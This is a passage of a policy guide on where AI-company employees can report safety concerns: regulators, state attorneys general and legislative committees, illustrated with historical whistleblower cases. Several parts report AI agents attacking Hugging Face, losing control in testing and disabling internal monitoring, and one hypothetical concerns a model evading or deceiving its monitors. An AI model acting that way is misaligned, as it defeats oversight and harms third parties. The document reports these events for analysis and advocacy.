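CMS inspectors could compare the laboratory's records with ordinary quality-control rules without having to decide whether the company's invention worked, which was a great advantage. Cheung could also describe the laboratory's daily work, so they knew where to look. An employee who can connect a new technology to a routine duty the company has neglected makes the regulator's job much easier.

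### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

A regulator with strong legal powers can still fail, as the SEC did with Bernard Madoff, who ran a fraudulent investment business in New York that paid earlier investors with money from later ones. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, warned the SEC about him for years. Markopolos worked for another investment company and had no access to the internal records of Madoff's firm, but he had tried to work out how Madoff produced such steady returns. He later told Congress that it took him only about four hours to see that something was wrong, according to The Washington Times (2009).

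Markopolos went to the SEC's Boston office in 2000 and 2001. In 2005 he sent the agency a much longer analysis, listing about 30 warning signs and arguing that Madoff was probably running the world's largest Ponzi scheme. One argument was that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more stock options than the market contained. The SEC could check this without understanding all of his analysis.

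The SEC had full jurisdiction over Madoff and the power to demand his records. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, including those from Markopolos. SEC staff conducted three examinations and two investigations, none of them competently, and never took the basic steps needed to establish whether Madoff was really trading. According to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*, Inspector General H. David Kotz concluded that the agency could have exposed the scheme well before Madoff confessed in December 2008 if it had followed up properly.

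Madoff told Kotz that he had expected to be caught in 2006, when he gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that holds shares for brokers. One enquiry there would have revealed that the shares did not exist, but nobody made it.

Kotz found no evidence that financial or personal ties to the Madoff family had influenced the staff, so this was mainly a failure of competence. Many of the staff assigned were inexperienced, and they accepted Madoff's answers too readily. An employee with internal records might have been harder to ignore than Markopolos. But he had already given the SEC enough to justify a simple check, and a better-written complaint would not have helped much if nobody verified it.

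The table applies the four questions to each body that received a warning, or should have.

| Recipient and subject | Jurisdiction | Expertise | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, Lochridge's dismissal | Yes, over retaliation | Yes for retaliation, no for the hull | Could order reinstatement, but not stop the dives | No investigation in ten months |
| Coast Guard, the Titan | Clearer in American waters than at the wreck | Marine safety, but little experience of submersibles | Could inspect and detain a vessel in American waters | Never received the email |
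| New York health department, Theranos | Limited for a laboratory in California | Yes | Limited | No visible effect in 2014 |
| CMS, Theranos | Yes | Yes | Could revoke the laboratory's certificate | Proposed sanctions within about six months |
| SEC, Madoff | Yes | Should have had it, but used inexperienced staff | Could demand records and go to court | No result for eight years after Markopolos's first approach |

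Only CMS did reasonably well on all four, and even it acted more than two years after Theranos began selling tests to the public. An employee can look up a regulator's jurisdiction and powers in the law, but will find it much harder to learn who will read the report or how long the queue is.

### What the SEC's figures can tell an employee

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower office after the Madoff scandal. The office received about 26,000 tips in the year to September 2026 and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The year before, it received about 27,000 tips and awarded just over $60 million to 48 people.

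People who receive awards in a given year mostly sent their tips years earlier, because the SEC must first investigate, win or settle the case, and then decide who deserves a share. Dividing 65 by 26,000 therefore doesn't show that the SEC acts on one tip in 400. Most of the 26,000 people who wrote in 2026 will have to wait before anyone can say what came of their tips.

Many useful tips also never earn an award. The SEC pays only if its case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million and it collects some of the money. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved staff a lot of time. This person qualified for an award but had been paid nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money. A tip that led the SEC to stop a small fraud would not appear in the award figures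 either.

The number of tips is misleading too. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025, and the same two sent over 14,000 the year before. Without them, the total would have risen from roughly 10,000 to 15,000, much faster than the official total did. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers also see a surge of tips because of artificial intelligence. More tips could lead to more good cases, but they also give SEC staff more to sort through.

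The number of denied awards is no better as a measure of how often the SEC acts on tips. The agency denied awards to 275 people in 2025, but many people claim a share of a case to which they contributed nothing. Its list of possible reasons for denial includes that the tip never reached enforcement staff, or that staff received it but didn't use it. The agency doesn't report how many denials were made for each reason. To show how often it acts on tips, it would have to report how many of one year's tips led staff to open or widen an investigation. The annual report doesn't include that figure.

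The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions in the 2023 financial year but only 348 in 2026, the lowest number in more than three decades, while tips rose from 18,000 to 26,000. The agency's leaders say they are concentrating on more serious cases, so a strong tip about a large fraud may be as likely to lead to enforcement as before, though a tip about a minor or unusual violation is probably less likely to.

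### The SEC complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its employees. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal regulators. If the allegations are true, the agreements probably broke Rule 21F-17, which protects communication with the SEC. The whistleblowers asked the agency to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it notify current and former staff of their rights.

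The complaint suited the SEC's jurisdiction, expertise and powers. Its lawyers did not need to know anything about AI to read a contract, and the rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have dropped the matter, still be investigating, or never have started. OpenAI responded to the report by saying that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. That change followed press coverage of Daniel Kokotajlo's case in May 2024, so the press deserves more credit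 than the SEC for the known changes.

A complaint about a model's safety would be harder for the SEC to assess. The SEC (2026) has set up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, but its job is to use AI tools to find fraud and review documents. That does not qualify its staff to judge whether a skipped test left a model dangerous. The engineer would still need to show the SEC that the company had misled investors.

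### What the public bodies for AI can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the most relevant expertise of any federal office. It was the AI Safety Institute until the government reorganised and renamed it in 2025. CAISI develops testing methods and evaluates models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its staff could probably understand the engineer's records faster than anyone at the SEC, and might be able to tell whether another test covered the same danger.

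However, CAISI is not a regulator. It tests American companies' models through voluntary agreements, and Congress has not given it the power to fine a developer, demand its records or stop a release. The tasks the Commerce Department gave it in 2025 did not include receiving disclosures from employees. Someone there might take a report seriously and ask the company about it, but the company could decline to answer.

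CAISI's lack of power may also weaken the engineer's legal protection, because a court might not accept an office that cannot issue orders as a "federal authority" under SB 53. The engineer could still rely on section 1102.5, but a colleague who warned CAISI about a danger that involved no violation of law could not.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, has a more definite role. Under SB 53, it runs the system for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

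The office must review the reports that developers send, but under SB 53 it "may" review those from the public, so an employee who uses the public system has no guarantee that their report will be reviewed. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it cannot fine developers or order them to withdraw a model. Its first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so there is little public evidence of how well it handles reports or how much it knows about AI.

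The missing test also fits the incident system poorly, because skipping a test is not in itself a critical safety incident. An employee would have a much better reason to contact the office if they had seen a model evade its monitoring during normal use in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Suppose a company wrote that its monitoring covered every internal use of a model, but an employee knew that one team had switched it off. The office might have no way to discover the error unless the employee reported it. It could then compare the employee's evidence with the company's summary, but someone else would have to impose any penalty.

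The engineer would save time by reporting the missing test directly to the attorney general, since only the attorney general could bring a case against the company.

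## When is a state attorney general a suitable recipient?

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. California's is the obvious choice for the engineer with the missing test. Attorneys general can also help employees whose concerns aren't covered by any AI law, because their main powers aren't tied to a particular industry.

A state attorney general can usually demand documents from almost any business before deciding whether to sue, whereas a specialist regulator such as the Coast Guard can act only on the subjects its statutes give it. Consumer-protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive conduct in general terms, so an attorney general can sue over practices that no legislator foresaw. Many attorneys general also supervise charities, which is relevant to concerns about OpenAI because it began as one.

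### Two insiders in the tobacco case

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the big tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers. Individual smokers who sued had nearly always lost, partly because the companies argued that smoking was the smokers' own choice, but the state had made no such choice. Moore still had to show what the companies knew, and two insiders helped him.

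Merrell Williams worked for a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that was sorting internal documents for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. From 1988 he secretly copied about 4,000 pages, some of which showed that the company had long known nicotine was addictive. The firm laid him off in 1992. After heart surgery the next year, he had a lawyer return a set of the documents and ask for compensation. The firm sued him and won a court order forbidding him to reveal the documents' contents. In spring 1994 he gave copies to Richard Scruggs, a private lawyer working on Mississippi's case.

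Williams risked jail for defying the order, and the company called him a thief. Scruggs later helped him buy a house, which made it easier to portray him as a paid informant. Williams's example is risky to follow. A court may stop an attorney general from using a company's confidential communications with its lawyers, so an employee who copies them could damage both the case and their own position. The 2016 trade-secret immunity does not solve this problem, because legal privilege is a separate rule.

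Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research. By his account, he asked the chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, to remove a flavouring from pipe tobacco because the flavouring might cause cancer, and Sandefur refused because sales would suffer. The company fired him in March 1993. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, and his severance terms included health insurance that his sick daughter needed.

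In November 1995 Wigand gave sworn testimony in Mississippi's suit, although a Kentucky court had ordered him not to disclose company secrets and might have jailed him when he returned home. Brown & Williamson sued him, and its investigators compiled a dossier of about 500 pages to discredit him. As Mississippi's attorney general, Moore could give Wigand a place to testify, but he had no power over the Kentucky court.

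Mississippi settled in July 1997 for more than $3 billion, and Brown & Williamson dropped its suit against Wigand that summer. In November 1998, 46 other states reached a settlement worth about $206 billion over 25 years, which also restricted tobacco advertising. It is hard to say how much of this the two men achieved, because dozens of states had sued by then and one manufacturer, Liggett, had settled separately in 1996. But the two men's evidence made it much harder for the companies to claim that they had not known.

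### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July and other incidents. The announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta relies on two broad laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community.

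Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The civil penalties could be small by comparison. They are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and Bonta has named two defendants. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 such incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

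*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Much of the known evidence came from OpenAI. The company supplied the figure of 80 incidents, and Bonta also cites the company's October report that agents working inside it had been able to disable monitoring. The public doesn't know whether any employee helped him. If one did, his office would have good reason to keep that confidential.

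On the day it sued OpenAI, the California attorney general's office asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch through its website (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta had served an investigative subpoena on the company that autumn. He alleges that it answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

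If that is accurate, an insider could help without handing over any documents. A lawyer who has never worked at an AI developer may not know that a particular monitoring log exists or which team keeps it. An employee who knows could tell the office what to ask for. The lawsuit also gives the state a second chance to get records through discovery, in which each side must produce evidence to the other, though a settlement could end that early.

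Florida's case shows a similar need for first-hand evidence. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. But in the complaint, he alleges everything except OpenAI's public statements "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for what a party believes but does not know first-hand. Someone who wrote or received one of the internal warnings could testify to it directly.

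### Calling California's hotline

California's attorney general must run a whistleblower hotline for reports of lawbreaking by any employer, and SB 53 lets covered employees use it for reports about AI. *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the office to refer calls to "the appropriate government authority" for review and possible investigation. Referral suits a complaint about unpaid wages, which another agency can handle, but only the attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53. The engineer should say so on the call and ask which team will receive the report.

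The hotline has not always offered much help. *Dropping a Dime in California* (2010), a post on the lawyer's blog California Corporate & Securities Law, describes a recorded message encouraging employees to notify an appropriate government agency. The office may well answer differently now, but the engineer would be wise to send a written report too and keep a dated copy.

The hotline statute requires the attorney general's office, and any agency that receives the referral, to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. It does not specify what happens after that. The Institute for Law & AI's analysis of SB 53 is therefore too pessimistic in stating that the channel to the attorney general has no confidentiality requirement.

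Under SB 53, the attorney general may forward a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The office must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the law does not list the employee's confidentiality among them. An employee who fears being identified can ask the office to remove identifying details before forwarding the report, but SB 53 does not require the office to agree.

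From January 2027 the attorney general must also publish an annual report on the disclosures it has reviewed from covered employees. The report must protect their confidentiality, so it will contain only anonymised totals. It should give the first official indication of how many safety staff use this route. However, SB 53 does not require the office to reveal how many disclosures led to an investigation or are still awaiting review, or to include disclosures from employees outside safety roles.

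### New York's appeal to AI workers

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an alert urging workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), anyone with inside knowledge can use the portal confidentially and anonymously. The alert did not identify any company or investigation.

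Anonymity is most useful if the office can still ask questions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019) explained that when the portal opened in 2019, people had to download Tor, software that conceals who is using a connection, and received a code for later messages. Investigators could therefore follow up without learning who had written. Before sending anything, a worker should check whether the portal still works this way, and should avoid using a company laptop.

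James cited three laws in particular:

- the RAISE Act, which she will be able to enforce in court once it takes effect;
- the SHIELD Act, which already requires companies to take reasonable care of private data;
- the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking.

New York's attorney general has pointed to her general authority over fraud and other illegal conduct. A false safety claim made in 2026 might therefore interest her office even though the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

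The appeal does not change anyone's legal protection. Someone who reports through the portal without first telling a supervisor, and whose employer later identifies them, would still need to fit one of the exceptions in New York's section 740 to be protected.

Staff in California can also write to New York's attorney general, Letitia James, but their legal protection may depend on what they report. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code probably protects a report of lawbreaking to her office, but SB 53 does not cover reports to another state's attorney general. A safety engineer who warned only her office about a danger that involved no lawbreaking would probably have no protection under either statute.

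### Charity law and the 2025 agreements

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and California treats a nonprofit's assets as dedicated to its charitable purpose. California's attorney general has the main responsibility for supervising such assets in the state, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* notes that Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has a role because OpenAI is incorporated there.

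This gave the two offices unusual influence in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. They could have gone to court to oppose the plan. In October 2025 OpenAI made commitments to both, and neither objected. The safety terms were unusually specific:

- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and halt the release of a model.
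- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

In 2024, OpenAI gave the committee power to delay releases, but the company could have revoked that power. Both offices now have a clear reason to investigate if an employee reports that executives bypassed the committee, or that directors weighed a launch's effect on investors against a safety warning. Few people outside the boardroom could discover either. The advocacy coalition EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to evaluate whether the nonprofit is keeping its commitments and providing independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project.

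The employee's protection is less clear, because breaking a promise to an attorney general may not be a violation that section 1102.5 covers. A lawyer might be able to connect the broken promise to charity law or to a false public statement about safety. Charity law gives the attorneys general no comparable authority over Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, which are not charities and have no charity as a parent.

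### Politics, staffing and lawful dangers

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California, New York and Delaware. Elected attorneys general can be bolder because they don't owe their jobs to the governor. When Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued tobacco companies, Governor Kirk Fordice went to court to stop the suit and failed. But an election can also replace the official who took an interest in a complaint. Thirteen new attorneys general, some of whom campaigned on AI safety, will take office in January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

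Attorneys general also choose their cases. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the office thought Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public, and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself. Musk's lawyer disputed this. Some employees also have interests that could raise doubts about their motives, such as a pending dispute with a manager or a job offer from a competitor. They would do better to tell the attorney general about these at the start than to let the company reveal them later.

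State attorneys general are more likely to lack technical knowledge than legal power. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California's attorney general obtain specialist expertise to evaluate reports of catastrophic risk. New York has begun to do this. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes a unit that James announced on 17 November 2026 to enforce AI laws and advise the rest of the office. Ten days later, she was still looking for lawyers to staff it. The engineer's report is fairly easy for a lawyer to follow because it compares a published promise with a record of what happened. A claim that a model has learned to deceive its monitors would be much harder to assess.

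A danger that breaks no law is the most difficult case. The Institute points out that even when SB 53 protects the person who reports such a danger, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene. Attorneys general seem to recognise their limits. In September 2026, attorneys general from 23 states told Congress that they were using existing state laws against AI developers but that federal oversight was "urgently needed", according to Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*.

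In his nuisance claim, Bonta argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value, which he can do without a statute about AI testing. If he wins, attorneys general could use the same reasoning against other dangerous practices that no specific law forbids. Until a court decides, California's office may be able to do little with a warning about a dangerous but lawful practice except pass it to someone else, such as the legislature.

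## What can a legislative committee do with a disclosure?

Legislators can act on a danger that breaks no law, because they can change the law. They investigate mostly through committees, each covering a field such as commerce or the courts. A committee of the U.S. Congress can force a company to hand over records, which makes it useful to an employee whose managers have a conflict of interest. But it cannot order the company to stop a dangerous practice or rehire a dismissed employee.

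### From a private conversation to a subpoena

An employee will usually deal with a committee's staff first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for legislators and their aides, informal staff contacts and voluntary requests make up most of the work of an investigation. Staff might interview the employee in private and then write to the company to ask for documents or a briefing, though the company can ignore the letter.

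A legislative committee can issue a subpoena, a formal order to testify or produce documents. The recipient cannot lawfully ignore a valid one. Many committees can also take depositions, which are private interviews under oath. Staff lawyers can conduct these without any member present and use them to check an accusation before anyone repeats it in public. A hearing puts the witnesses' answers on the public record. If the committee finds evidence of a crime, it can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute.

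The Justice Department also decides whether to prosecute someone who wilfully defies a subpoena. The offence carries up to a year in prison, but a conviction may not get the committee its documents. Congress can instead ask a federal court to order the person to comply. That suits a committee that wants evidence, though a determined company could prolong the case.

A committee can compel evidence only on subjects within its jurisdiction, and only for a legislative purpose. An inquiry into whether Congress should require AI developers to run the tests they promise would easily qualify, but one meant only to punish the engineer's manager would not.

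### Who can make the company answer

A member of Congress who sympathizes with an employee may have no power to compel anything. The table shows who has that power, based on the manual and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). The ranking member is the most senior member of the minority party on a committee.

| Recipient in Congress | Can they subpoena the company? | What else can they do? |
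|---|---|---|
| Chair of a House committee | Yes, on almost all committees without the minority's consent | Call hearings, direct staff and, on most committees, order depositions |
| Chair of a Senate committee | Usually only if the ranking member agrees | Call hearings and direct staff |
| Ranking member | No | Work with other minority members to call some witnesses at a hearing |
| Any other member | No | Write to the company, question witnesses and speak publicly |

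In the Senate, the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue subpoenas without the ranking member's consent. An employee who expects the company to resist may want to start with one of those chairs.

Members without subpoena power cannot compel a company to answer, but they can question it publicly, as twenty members of Congress did in a letter to OpenAI about its dismissal of safety researchers. A statute also lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from a federal agency, though not from a company. Such a request could help an employee who warned an agency and heard nothing back.

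Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so many of today's ranking members are likely to become chairs. The House will also have to renew most of its committees' power to take depositions, which it granted only for the current Congress. An employee who tells both the chair and the ranking member now, in December 2026, would not have to start again with someone new in January, provided both offices can be trusted with the information.

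### How far an office will keep a secret

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises House members and their staff on working with whistleblowers and publishes guidance for whistleblowers, but it cannot receive disclosures itself. Its *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* says that congressional offices have more work than they can handle and need not take up anyone's case. It recommends that employees first consult an experienced lawyer and agree on ground rules with each office, including how confidential the employee wants to stay and how the office may use the evidence.

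The House has one firm rule on confidentiality, Clause 21 of its code of conduct. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* explains that, with some exceptions, House offices must not publicly reveal a protected whistleblower's identity without prior written consent. The rule covers only people whose disclosures to Congress are protected by a federal law. Whether a disclosure is protected is "a matter of law and fact", according to the *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy*. An employee with no federal protection against dismissal may therefore have no claim to confidentiality under the rule either.

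Clause 21 also does not bind the Senate, and an employee cannot sue a House office for violating it. For many people who approach Congress from private companies, confidentiality depends on the usual practices of the staff they happen to contact.

Even careful staff can accidentally reveal a whistleblower's identity. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Infosec Guidance* warns that some information is so specific that a whistleblower's "facts are their signature". If a committee asked the engineer's company about one missing test on one model, the manager could probably guess who had talked. Staff could hide the source better by asking for records of every safety test the company had promised in the past year.

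The Ombuds advises whistleblowers to begin with a short summary and a timeline, and not to hand over documents at first contact. Although Congress is free to receive trade secrets, the employee might not be allowed to share them, and the employer might sue or accuse the employee of theft. Giving the committee a list of documents to request from the company is safer, as it is with an attorney general.

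Accuracy matters from the first meeting, because knowingly lying to staff conducting a committee investigation is a crime even if the witness is not under oath. The penalty is up to five years in prison. An honest mistake is not a crime, but a witness should still separate what they saw from what they inferred.

### The inspectors who went over the regulator's head

In 2007, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, two inspectors in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office in Texas that oversaw Southwest Airlines, believed that their supervisor was protecting the airline. Southwest flew 46 Boeing 737s on nearly 60,000 flights without compulsory checks for cracks in the fuselage. In March 2007 it told the FAA about the missed checks, but the supervisor, Douglas Gawadzinski, let the planes keep carrying passengers while Southwest caught up on them. The airline found cracks in six of the planes.

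Boutris had pressed for tougher action against Southwest before. According to AviationPros' *FAA Blasted on Safety*, Gawadzinski rejected his recommendation and had a "letter of concern" sent to the airline instead. Boutris later found that Southwest had not corrected the problems. MPR News' *Too cozy?* (2008) reported that he also alleged Southwest had hired a former FAA inspector to exploit the inspector's connections at the agency.

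The inspectors took their evidence to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' disclosures. The Special Counsel found a "substantial likelihood" that their allegations were true, according to ABC News' *Inspectors*. The committee therefore didn't have to rely only on the word of two men in dispute with their boss.

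The committee held a public hearing on 3 April 2008. Peters testified that a former manager had come into his office, said the family in his photographs was important, and then told him his actions could put his job at risk (CBS News' *FAA Whistleblower Says He Was Threatened*). The chairman, James Oberstar, described the FAA's conduct as "bordering on corruption" (PBS's *FAA Inspectors Claim Agency Was Lax on Safety Enforcement*). In a report that day, the Transportation Department's inspector general supported the inspectors and called for immediate changes to the FAA's oversight of airlines (The Washington Times, 2008).

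The committee did not call Gawadzinski, because it expected him to refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him. He still worked for the FAA but no longer made safety decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Southwest whistle blowers testify* (2008).

The FAA proposed to fine Southwest $10.2 million for the missed inspections, and the airline settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The FAA announced the proposed fine about four weeks before the hearing, so the hearing did not cause it. But by then the committee's investigators had the inspectors' documents, and the FAA knew that Congress was looking into the matter. The agency also began checking other airlines in March 2008, and several had to ground aircraft.

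Boutris and Peters were still FAA inspectors when they testified, but employees in their office had suffered for speaking up. Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* describes testimony that one FAA employee lost his post as an office manager, another was pressured to seek a transfer, and a third temporarily lost his role overseeing Southwest after the airline complained. The committee could expose this treatment but had no power to compensate anyone.

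In 2012 Congress passed a law that created an office within the FAA to investigate employees' safety disclosures and barred former inspectors from representing an airline to the agency for two years after overseeing it. Those reforms directly addressed what Boutris and Peters had reported, but they took almost four years. The inspectors' case was also unusually easy for legislators to take up, because Congress controls the FAA's budget and could ask anyone to compare a list of compulsory checks with the airline's records.

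### Frances Haugen and three recipients at once

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research, some of it on Instagram's effects on teenagers, before she left the company in 2021. She gave the material to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles on it in September, and her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors. In October she testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. According to The Signals Network's *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022), she had worked with congressional offices that already focused on technology and whose members sat on the relevant committees.

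Frances Haugen's complaints to the SEC brought her under Dodd-Frank's whistleblower protections, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of securities fraud to Congress. The newspaper she went to could publish without waiting for a committee to schedule a hearing, but neither law protected her for talking to it. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram after the first articles and before she testified, so the pause was probably due more to the press than to her testimony.

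Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The SEC has not announced any penalty based on Frances Haugen's complaints. State attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram weeks after her testimony, and more than 40 of them sued its owner, Meta, in 2023. A hearing can therefore be useful because other officials are watching, even if the committee itself achieves little.

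### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the arbitration order

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta argued that the book broke her severance agreement, and an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and disparaging the company. She still testified on 9 April to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. She alleged that the company had worked with Chinese officials on censorship tools and misled Congress about its dealings with China. Meta called her testimony false and "divorced from reality". Hawley said the company was threatening her with $50,000 in damages for each breach.

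A court would probably be reluctant to punish someone for answering a committee's questions, whatever a private contract says. But the hearing did not lift the order against Wynn-Williams, and she still risked heavy costs for repeating her account elsewhere. A witness in her position can ask the committee for a "friendly subpoena", which the Congressional Research Service describes as a way to give willing witnesses legal protection when a confidentiality law would otherwise restrict their testimony. The subpoena would also help a witness show that a contract should not have kept them silent, but it would not cover interviews after the hearing.

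Shortly before she testified, her disclosures led members of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations to open an inquiry into Meta's efforts in China and ask the company for records. The inquiry has led to no known penalty, but a subcommittee has no power to impose one.

### What AI insiders have achieved

On 17 September 2024, another Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from former insiders at AI companies, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff. Saunders testified that there were long periods when security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's controls and steal its most advanced models.

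This disclosure was much more useful to a committee than a general warning, because OpenAI would have had records of who could access the models, and senators could have demanded them. No published investigation followed. Several witnesses also asked for better whistleblower protection. Hawley, then the subcommittee's ranking member, later co-sponsored Senator Grassley's pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

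Grassley has also heard from AI insiders in private. His office quotes him as saying that some had come to him wanting to expose problems, and that non-disclosure agreements deter others. Whistleblowing International Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* estimates that dozens of technology workers have quietly informed journalists and policymakers for each one who has gone public. This is an advocacy group's impression, not a count, but it is a good reason not to judge Congress only by its hearings. A private disclosure may have led to a well-aimed question or a clause in a bill without the public knowing.

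Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, took his concerns to the public first. In early September 2026 he published a statement on X about his decision to leave Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Business Today's *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set to testify*. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business said that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon's statement may well have influenced them, but the timing alone cannot show how much. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) notes that a coordinated slowdown still faced several obstacles.

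On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council that the companies did not know how to control AI systems and that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of them on the current path. This was mainly a warning about the whole industry, so the council could not check it against a company's records as easily as it could check Saunders's claim about security.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to the council's hearing after the speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she might subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it. When she asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and that the percentage did not matter.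 Dwyer added that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans can control them. An employee who has seen OpenAI do otherwise can now compare the evidence with a specific public statement.

Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward on the record or confidentially. The council was considering bills on outside safety checks and whistleblower protection, none of which had become law at the time of the hearing. One would have paid 25% of the money recovered to a person whose complaint led the city to enforce its AI rules, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. A city council can pass a bill faster than Congress can but has far less control over companies that train their models in other states.

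### The gap in federal protection

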